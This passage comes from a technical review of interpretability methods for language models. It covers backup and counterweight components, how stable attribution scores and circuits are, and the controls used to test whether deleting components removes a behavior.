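A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, sometimes an extreme one. If the activation a is 5 and the partner's value a′ is 3, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −4, far past the partner's value.

At each dose, the researchers measure a later component r's contribution, Eᵣ(λ). This is the drop in the behavior measure when r takes the value it has on the partner prompt, with the main component held at the matching dose there. Their affine law states that

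Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ·λ

where ownᵣ is r's contribution when the main signal is absent, and γᵣ is how strongly r responds to that signal. They call r a counterweight if γᵣ is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements runs from −1.06 at a dose of 1, through −0.33 at 0, to 0.40 at −1. An experimenter who applied only a dose of 0 would record 0.73 of repair, although the neuron only reduced its opposition.

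In the main experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 later components, mostly neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They fitted a line to each component's responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines predicted the responses at doses of ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

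These results establish a smooth, graded response more firmly than a linear one. The 68 components passed a test for a nonzero slope, which a curved response can also pass. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, and linear interpolation between neighboring measurements predicted the responses at those doses with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses leveled off and the linear law no longer held. The main experiment covers only one task and one answer position, and selecting components by their vocabulary affects the ratio of counterweights to relays.

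### Telling a backup from a counterweight

A negative slope fits either account. In the following example, the main component contributes 1, and removing it corresponds to a dose of 0.

| Quantity | With a dormant backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Other component's contribution, intact | 0 | −0.7 |
| Other component's contribution after the removal | 0.7 | 0 |
| Behavior in the intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
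| Behavior after the removal | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fitted line | 0.7 − 0.7λ | −0.7λ |
| Effect of then ablating the other component | Behavior falls to 0 | None |

The removal lowers the behavior by 0.3 in both columns, and the slopes are equal. Freezing the other component at its intact output also lowers it by 0.7 in both, so freezing tests can't distinguish the accounts. The accounts differ in the behavior that remains. An editor still has to remove the other component if it is a backup, but is finished if it is a counterweight. CoAx can tell them apart here because the backup's effect grows after the removal, while the counterweight's shrinks.

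Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to the name task in GPT-2 small by swapping the two names and dosing heads 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for the negative name mover 10.7, followed by −0.13 for the backup 11.2. They conclude that the reported backups reflect a coupling already active in the intact model.

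That fits head 10.7 well but the documented backups only partly. Gong and colleagues found the graded response that the law predicts. As they scaled the name movers down to zero in four equal steps, the average loss from also ablating one backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.104. But the loss was already positive in the intact model, so on average these heads weakly supported the right name there instead of opposing it. Releasing opposition also can't explain why a logit difference of 2.29 remains without the name movers. Something must still supply the right name, and the backups' direct contribution of 1.68 is the largest identified part.

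The studies conflict over individual heads. Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. However, the interventions differ. Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention on two and let the third respond.

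*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of repair on the name task in other models. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from weaker suppression of that name, 0.51 from increases elsewhere, and the rest from normalization. In the Pythia models, they removed similar amounts of direct contribution and then froze the heads that respond to the removal. A negative drop means the logit difference rose.

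| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backups frozen | Drop with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Suppressors did most of the repair in the smallest model, while backups did more in the two larger ones. This split is approximate, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressors per model and treated other heads with rising contributions as backups, so some of those may be unidentified suppressors. The larger models also repaired less overall, so a removal tested on a small model may not have the same effect on a large one.

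A decisive test in GPT-2 small would remove all three name movers together and report each candidate head's total contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal. A backup's contribution should start near zero and become positive, while a counterweight's should start negative and rise toward zero. Ablating each candidate after the removal would provide a second check, since the logit difference should fall only when the ablated head is a backup.

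### A procedure for editing a model

An editor doesn't need to settle the general question, because the same measurements show what to remove next.

1. Remove the first set and measure the behavior on new prompts. Stop if it is at or below the level that counts as absence.
2. If the behavior remains, score every other component again in the edited network and subtract its score in the intact network.
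3. Repeat this after removing several random sets of the same size. Keep only the candidates whose growth exceeds what the random removals produce.
4. Ablate each remaining candidate on top of the first removal. Keep those that lower the behavior, and leave those that have no effect or raise it.
5. Remove the confirmed candidates together, add them to the removed set, and return to step 1.

Step 4 is necessary because growth measures any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the behavior. Each later round requires only about half the runs of the first, since the intact scores don't change and can be reused. Gong and colleagues describe this reuse, but their experiments add only one round of backups, so the value of further rounds is untested.

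Adaptive greedy selection would instead remove whichever component now has the largest effect on the behavior. This may reduce the behavior faster, but it can pick components that the whole model relies on. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers plus the eight heads with the largest effects on the output after the first removal. Predictions on unrelated text changed more than three times as much as when they chose the eight heads whose effects had grown the most. Subtracting each component's score in the intact model therefore helps protect the model's other abilities.

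The editor should also stop if a round damages the behavior no more than removing random components does, or if it harms other abilities beyond an acceptable limit. If the behavior survives at that point, low growth doesn't prove that no backups remain, because two complete backups can each hide the other's effect. Ablating random halves of the leading candidates from several different scores can reveal such a pair if both are among the candidates. If those joint ablations also fail, the editor should report that the behavior survived and not describe the removed set as its cause.

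## Checking that the scores are stable

A search for backups starts from a first set of removed components, and a different sample of prompts might have led the editor to remove a different set. Scores are unstable if a change that should make little difference shifts them a lot. Researchers have studied four such changes, some of which matter more than others to someone who wants to delete components once from one fixed model.

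| What changes | Example | Importance for a one-off deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Faint noise added to an image | Low, unless an outsider can tamper with the scoring prompts |
| The sample of prompts | A new batch of questions, or new wording | High, because the deletion has to work on prompts outside the sample |
| The method's settings | Another metric or ablation | High while choosing the set, though ablation can settle which choice was better |
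| The trained model | Retraining with another random seed | None, unless the editor reuses the list on another model |

### Small changes to the input

Early work tested the stability of scores for inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that alter its explanation but not its label. They took 512 ImageNet photos that a network classified correctly and scored the pixels with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces changes in activation back to the input. One attack tried to lower the importance of the highest-scoring pixels by adjusting the image in 300 small steps, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The altered photos looked the same to a person and kept their labels, but all three methods could give very different explanations for them.

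A function can stay nearly constant while its gradient changes direction. For example, 0.01·sin(100x) never varies by more than 0.02, but its slope ranges from −1 to 1. When an input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient scores are therefore unstable wherever the function curves sharply, even if the output barely changes.

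A small change in the input can change removal-based scores by only a limited amount if v satisfies a Lipschitz condition. This means that moving the input from x to x′ changes v(S) by at most L·‖x − x′‖ for every set S. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, so it changes by at most 2L·‖x − x′‖. Every semivalue is an average of marginal contributions, so the same bound applies to it. The condition has to hold for the ablated networks as well as the intact one, so testing only the intact model can't establish it. Even when the condition holds, two nearly tied components can switch ranks, because the bound limits only changes in scores.

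A model's builder can also deliberately make removal-based scores misleading. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering the input's features and recording how the output changes, and the altered inputs often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building classifiers in which a random forest sent realistic inputs to a rule that used only race or gender, and altered inputs to a rule that ignored both. They tested these classifiers on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The classifiers discriminated on real cases, but the researchers report that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

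None of these experiments scored internal components, but a network might likewise behave differently when components are missing, which would undermine claims about how the intact network works. This is less of a problem when the goal is to delete components, because the edited model will run in the ablated state, which the final ablation test measures directly.

### Different samples of prompts

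For internal components, the best evidence on stability is about how scores vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So the effects themselves differ between prompts, and the gradient estimate adds more variation.

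How much this matters depends on how close the scores are. If the difference between two components' scores has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across prompts, an average over m prompts ranks them correctly with probability of about

Φ(Δ·√m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two scores average 0.50 and 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and vary independently. Then 100 prompts give the right order only 61% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,400 prompts. If the averages were 0.50 and 0.25, 100 prompts would almost always be enough. The components near the cutoff for the top k are the ones most likely to change.

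Méloux and colleagues then rebuilt whole circuits with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each the size of the original and drawn from it with replacement. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 small. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an average of at least 0.8, or about 89% shared, over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

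Paraphrased prompts gave a higher average of 0.80, but that figure leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it may understate how much wording matters. For that task, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits inside a group and almost none between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favored singular verbs instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. An editor can at least score each template separately and test the deletion on templates not used for scoring.

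A better estimator can reduce the variation between batches of the same kind of prompt. EAP-IG gives the gradients along its path equal weight, while Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each one by how far the activation moves during that step:

EAP-IG: (a(1) − a(0)) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a dα

CEAP: ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a · (da/dα) dα

Let a model's output be M = y₁² + 0.8·y₂, with activations y₁ = α² and y₂ = α as α goes from 0 to 1. Patching y₁ back to its starting value changes M by 1, and patching y₂ changes it by 0.8. CEAP gives these same scores, but the EAP-IG formula gives y₁ only 0.67 and ranks it second. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's measure always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here. In tests on four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits often overlapped more across batches of 1,000 prompts than EAP-IG's did, and otherwise overlapped about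 as much.

### Different settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit discovery on the name task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. This figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections (a Jaccard index of 0.001), and about 18% of all pairs contain one circuit of each of these sizes.

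Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer. Mahale found that 27% of such pairs disagreed about whether early, middle or late layers dominated the circuit, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the scores carry information, but less than a single published circuit suggests. Mahale also compared short descriptions of each circuit's size and dominant layers, which differed in 73.2% of all pairs. Using the same evaluation metric reduced this to 59.4%, while using the same random sample of prompts left it at 73.1%. The study covers one model and one task.

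Settings had uneven effects in Méloux and colleagues' experiments too. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical circuit for each task. The lowest overlap was below 0.1 on two tasks but 0.53 on subject–verb agreement. These circuits had only 3 to 33 connections, so replacing a few of them changes the overlap a lot.

As with the baseline, the settings should match the planned edit, because disagreement between settings isn't sampling noise and can't be averaged away. If several methods are still defensible, such as EAP-IG and RelP, ablating each one's top-k set shows which set has the larger effect when removed.

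### Retraining and the impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated (collinear) features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
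- Complete: the ranking puts every pair in order, with no ties.

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. For two such features, j and k, one training run gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it puts j first for both models. But a faithful ranking would have to put k first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

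The premise holds in practice for some features. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree models. But correlation alone is not enough to make rankings unstable. In a consumer loan dataset, the correlated features differed clearly in importance, and none of their rankings were unstable.

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages SHAP scores over many models trained with different seeds. Equally useful features then tend toward a tie, so the ranking becomes more stable but no longer orders every pair. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, but separating features with close scores takes many models. The two cell measurements still swapped order in 30% of comparisons when each average covered 25 models, and the researchers estimate that a reliable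 order would require about 120.

The theorem doesn't limit scores for the components of one fixed model, because its definition of stability compares different trained models and the editor has only one. Ranking the components by that model's own scores is faithful by definition, and complete unless two scores tie. Averaging scores over other models would describe networks that the editor isn't changing.

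Such an average would also be hard to interpret because head 6 in layer 9 has no fixed counterpart after retraining, whereas "income" is the same feature in every credit model. If we swap all the weights of two heads in the same layer, the network computes the same function, and their scores swap too. The Rashomon property therefore holds trivially for any two such heads with different scores, and averaging over all relabelings would give every head in a layer the same score. Matching heads by layer may not work either. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a finding by Rivière and Trott that the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses appear in different layers depending on the random seed.

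Caraker and colleagues' evidence on transformers concerns words rather than components. They fine-tuned five copies of the language model DistilBERT and scored words by how much attention each word received. The order of 14.5% of neighboring pairs was unstable, a result they call preliminary. For an editor, the practical lesson is to score the components again before applying an old list to a retrained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many equally good models.

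### Unstable scores and stable errors

If two equally good samples of prompts produce different top-k sets, neither set alone can support the claim that its components are responsible for the behavior, which is a strong reason to distrust unstable scores. But different sets can still lead to the same result when someone edits the model. For example, if components A and B produce the behavior only together, noise may determine which one ranks first, but removing either one ends the behavior.

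*CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits in Gemma-2-2B and uses them to construct vectors that steer the model away from toxic or sycophantic answers. Circuits found from two samples of examples had an overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but steering reduced each behavior by nearly the same amount with either sample. The method averages over many features, which smooths out changes in individual connections, so the effects of deleting components might vary more between samples. The comparison also used only two samples.

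Stable scores can be wrong every time. Attribution patching gives a fully saturated component a score of zero on every prompt, with no variation at all, and exact leave-one-out scores do the same for two perfect duplicates. In statistical terms,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

and resampling prompts estimates only the variance. The curvature error that Zhang and Wang measured is largely bias, so adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports another systematic error, in small transformers trained to sort or reverse sequences. Gradient scores there could overlook components responsible for generalization, even though the study used 50 batches of data to compute them. Only exact patching or ablation can expose this kind of error.

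### Resampling the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a formal guarantee. They delete each prompt with probability p, run circuit discovery on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. The decision is safe against any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where r is the largest whole number with

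r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

A run deletes all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, and the edits then make no difference. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − pʳ. The formula ensures that a rate above τ stays above one half, so the component is still included in most runs. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five would require deleting about 89% of the prompts in each run.

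On the name task, certified circuits kept full accuracy with 13% of GPT-2 small's connections, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30%. This is evidence that the certified connections are sufficient for the task. Someone deleting components shouldn't simply discard those on which the method abstains, because some of them may also be able to sustain the behavior.

An editor can get most of the practical benefit from a simpler bootstrap:

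1. Score every component on each prompt separately and save the results.
2. Draw a sample of the original size with replacement, average the saved scores, and list the top k. Repeat this 1,000 times, which requires no further runs of the model.
3. Report how often each component appears in the top k.
4. Repeat the exercise drawing whole templates instead of single prompts, to estimate the effect of new wording.
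5. Ablate the stable components on new prompts, first alone and then together with the borderline ones.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, calls a connection stable if it appears in more than 90% of runs, borderline at 50% to 90%, and unstable below 50%. It also found that stability rose steadily with the number of examples, so if connections appear in too few runs, the first step should be to add prompts.

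The frequencies always sum to k, which makes them easier to interpret. Suppose k is 3 and the results are 100% for A, 97% for B, 52% for C, 49% for D and 2% for all other components combined. C and D are nearly tied for third place, and a single ranking would have included one and left out the other. The editor should ablate A and B with C, then with D, and then with both. If ablating all four reduces the behavior far more than ablating either set of three, C and D may each compensate when the other is removed, so the editor needs to ablate both.

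## Testing whether the behavior is gone and whether the scores explain it

Even a stable list of components has to be tested by removing those components from the model. Comparing the behavior before and after is not enough, because the behavior can decrease for reasons unrelated to the scores. For example, a model that can no longer form sentences also stops giving harmful answers. Five tests help narrow down why the behavior decreased.

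| Test | What the editor compares | Explanation that a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | The behavior before and after the removal, on prompts that played no part in choosing the set | The effect extends only to the scoring prompts |
| Random control | The drop from the chosen set and from random sets of the same size and kind | Any removal of this size would do as much damage |
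| Cross-task control | The drop from the chosen set and from the top components for unrelated tasks | The set consists of parts that nearly every task needs |
| Other abilities | Performance on unrelated tasks before and after the removal | The removal weakens the whole model |
| Recovery | The behavior under new wording and after brief retraining | The behavior is still there but harder to reach |

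In an invented example, a model complies with 80% of harmful requests, and someone removes the 20 heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores for this behavior. All figures come from held-out prompts.

| Components removed | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| Top 20 for harmful answers | 12% | 31% |
| 20 random ones of the same types | 66% | 58% |
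| Top 20 for arithmetic | 15% | 29% |

Removing the 20 components with the highest attribution scores for harmful answers lowers harmful answers by 68 points, while random removals lower them by only 14. But removing the top 20 for arithmetic lowers them by 65 points, and removing either set eliminates more than half of the model's correct answers to ordinary questions. The top 20 for harmful answers are therefore mostly components that the model needs for everything, and the comparison with random removals doesn't show that they are responsible for harmful answers in particular.

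### Building a random control

A random control should match the chosen set in everything except how the editor selected it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, which type of component to ablate, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and which set of components to ablate. A control should keep the first five the same and change only the set.

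In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared chosen attention heads with ten random sets from the same layers, across four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu chose the heads by their attention patterns rather than attribution scores, but the control works the same way for either. The table shows some of the accuracy losses in percentage points.

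| Model and task | Loss from chosen heads | Loss from random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, naming a later year | 69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMoE, the name task | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo 1B, continuing a sequence | 80.5 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE, continuing a sequence | 2 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

The first two results are strong evidence that the chosen heads matter. In the third, removing the five chosen heads reduced accuracy to zero, but removing five random heads caused most of the same drop. All five chosen heads were in the first layer, which processes the raw input, so losing almost any of its heads is harmful. The control therefore doesn't show whether the chosen heads do anything special for sequences.

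The number of random sets also matters. With a single random set, Xu measured a loss of 40.7 points in OLMo, which made the chosen heads look twice as damaging as random ones. With ten sets, the ratio fell to 1.4. In Pythia, the effects of random sets on the sequence task ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing random whole layers produced similar variation because some draws included critical early layers.

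A simple way to summarize the comparison is to count how many of m random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one. If b of them do, the estimated probability that a random set does that much damage is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With ten random sets, this estimate can't fall below 9%, and reaching 1% takes at least 99 sets.

A set of components can also easily beat a random control without being specific to the behavior. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroing 3.8 million weights that compute attention keys in Gemma-3-1B cut the average length of a response from 27.4 to 2.9. Zeroing the same number of random weights left it at 27.3. The key weights matter more than random ones, but zeroing them removed far more than one behavior, because the model hardly responded afterward.

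Accuracy can also understate the effect of removing components. When Xu removed the five heads chosen for the task of naming a later year in OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while the logit difference fell by 1.98 from about 5.

### Important for the task, but not specific to it

Li and Subramani ran both the random and the cross-task controls on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

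For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored the components with EAP-IG or RelP and listed the top 10%. The task's set S contains the components in at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to S. The researchers then set the components in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

Let acc(S) be the accuracy after removing S, acc(∅) the accuracy of the intact model, and C a random set outside S with the same number of components of each type. Then

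necessity = [acc(C) − acc(S)] / acc(∅)

For the cross-task control, let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points that task A loses when task B's set is removed. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Necessity is zero if the set does no more damage than random components. The gap is zero if the set does no more damage to its own task than the other tasks' sets do. In the invented example above, with only one other task, necessity would be (66 − 12)/80 = 0.68 and the gap would be 68 − 65 = 3 points.

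| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The sets of heads and MLP blocks chosen by EAP-IG were consistent across examples and did far more damage than the random control. But each task's set damaged that task barely more than the other tasks' sets did, mainly because the sets contained largely the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

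This overlap also causes a problem for the random control. The EAP-IG sets contain more than half of each model's MLP blocks, so too few remain outside a set to match it exactly. For addition, the set includes about 24 of the 26 blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the measured necessity of 0.56 may therefore come from losing MLP blocks in general. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares sets that all contain many MLP blocks.

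Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components exclusive to one task, sparing those the two shared. They counted only components that appeared in every example's list. The removal usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task the components came from. Addition was the only exception: its exclusive components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

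The choice of scoring method also strongly affected which components were in the sets. For heads and MLP blocks, it mattered more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For sets of equal size, this means sharing about 37% and 72% of their components. Among neurons, the two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by 0.16, but sets for different tasks had almost no overlap, except when both tasks were science questions.

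### Choosing the unit to remove

These results favor deleting neurons rather than whole heads or MLP blocks when the goal is to remove a single behavior. Deleting an MLP block removes thousands of neurons that may serve different tasks. But reuse of neurons across prompts is low, and a permanent deletion needs one fixed list, which can't include whichever neurons matter for each new prompt.

This can fail, as it did in the name task, where removing the neuron-level set left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name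 at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

Features did not otherwise solve the problem. Their average reuse in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition, and their specificity was about the same. Feature sets were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242, which makes them easier to inspect but does not make deleting them more reliable.

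It is sensible to start with neurons or another fine-grained unit and check reuse before planning a deletion. If reuse is low, the held-out test matters most, because the list may miss components that other prompts depend on. If only whole heads or blocks give a stable list, the cross-task control and the test of other abilities matter most. Li and Subramani studied short answers in fairly small models, so the results might differ for larger models or longer outputs.

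### Other abilities and recovery

The cross-task control and the test of other abilities can disagree. Suppose a harmful behavior requires both component X and component Y, while arithmetic requires only Y. Removing X ends the behavior and leaves arithmetic intact, as the editor wants. But removing Y, the top component for arithmetic, also ends the behavior, so X has a specificity gap of zero. An editor can therefore accept a small gap if a broad test of other abilities finds little damage. The gap matters more for the claim that the set distinguishes this behavior from others.

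If other abilities get worse, the cause may be the model's organization as well as the scores. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the methods for removing knowledge fixed. With all three methods, models that represented different kinds of knowledge more separately lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

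Recovery tests should include rephrased prompts and some further training. However, the further training may teach the model the behavior again, rather than reveal that it remained. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA*, a set of models for testing the removal of personal details. They retrain the model on questions about other people, then prompt it repeatedly for the deleted details. Any that come back must have remained in the model, because the retraining data didn't include them. Training data that can't teach the behavior is harder to find for a behavior such as giving harmful answers. Researchers can instead give the same training to a comparable model that never had the behavior, and check whether the edited model acquires it faster.

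If the behavior returns after retraining, the edit didn't remove it permanently, but that doesn't prove the scores were wrong. The removed components may have caused the original behavior, and retraining may have led other components to produce it again.

### Editing success does not track localization

Passing all five tests would make the edit useful, but it is less clear whether it would also confirm the scores. Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model stores something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model.

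They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers. If p is the probability of the right answer, the tracing effect is

(p with restored activations − p with noise) / (p on the original prompt − p with noise)

An effect of 1 means that restoring those activations fully restores the answer. The researchers then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes an MLP block's weights to make the model give a chosen false answer. If q is the probability of that false answer, the edit's score is

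(q after the edit − q before) / (1 − q before)

If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

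This result is less striking because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. They found a similar lack of connection when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

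They suggest that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some do. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that there is no strictly determined set of parameters that training has to change to remove knowledge.

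### The best edit at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked what would happen if researchers made the best possible edit at each location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes were the supposed location of truthfulness.

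The researchers first used an existing method that adds a fixed direction to each selected head's output, pointing from the average for false answers toward the average for true ones. They scored the results by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer. The 16 selected heads scored much higher than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that the behavior is located in the selected heads.

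Next, they trained the edit instead of fixing its direction in advance. The training data paired a true and a false answer to each question, and the objective increased the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a set target. In each layer, the edit adds the following to the residual stream:

⟨a, o⟩ · Σ W_h b_h, with the sum over the selected heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. The learned parameters are a, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and b_h, which sets what the edit writes through head h. Setting b_h to zero for every unselected head confines the edit to the selected heads.

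Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every head. But trained edits to random heads often worked just as well, even for the same random sets that had done badly with the fixed directions. The selected heads' earlier advantage therefore came from the editing method and not from a special role for those heads.

Editing sixteen heads might offer too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning everything, though none of the five heads had an accurate probe. The originally selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares given answers instead of writing its own.

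The formula may explain why location mattered so little. The residual stream is shared, so later layers can respond to a useful signal whichever head adds it. A single head can write in 128 independent directions, and the edit needs only one. Although a single-head edit writes through only one head, its strength depends on o, so it can use information from every head in the layer.

This experiment shows that a successful trained edit is weak evidence for any method of choosing locations, unless equally well-trained edits at random locations fail. The experiment isn't evidence against methods such as EAP-IG, because probe accuracy is not an attribution score. Edits at random locations can also work fairly well in image models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) retrains selected units to stop a model from drawing a concept.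 Retraining the selected units scored 97 on the paper's measure of erasure. Retraining random units scored 67 when they were matched by number and 74 when they were matched by trainable parameters.

### Is deletion a stricter test?

Deletion is much less likely to produce this kind of success because it involves no training, and so can't build a new mechanism that overrides the old one, as retraining can. If removing a set of components ends a behavior and removing random sets doesn't, the intact model probably depended on something in that set. In Xu's experiments, random deletions outside the earliest layers often had almost no effect, unlike the trained edits at random heads.

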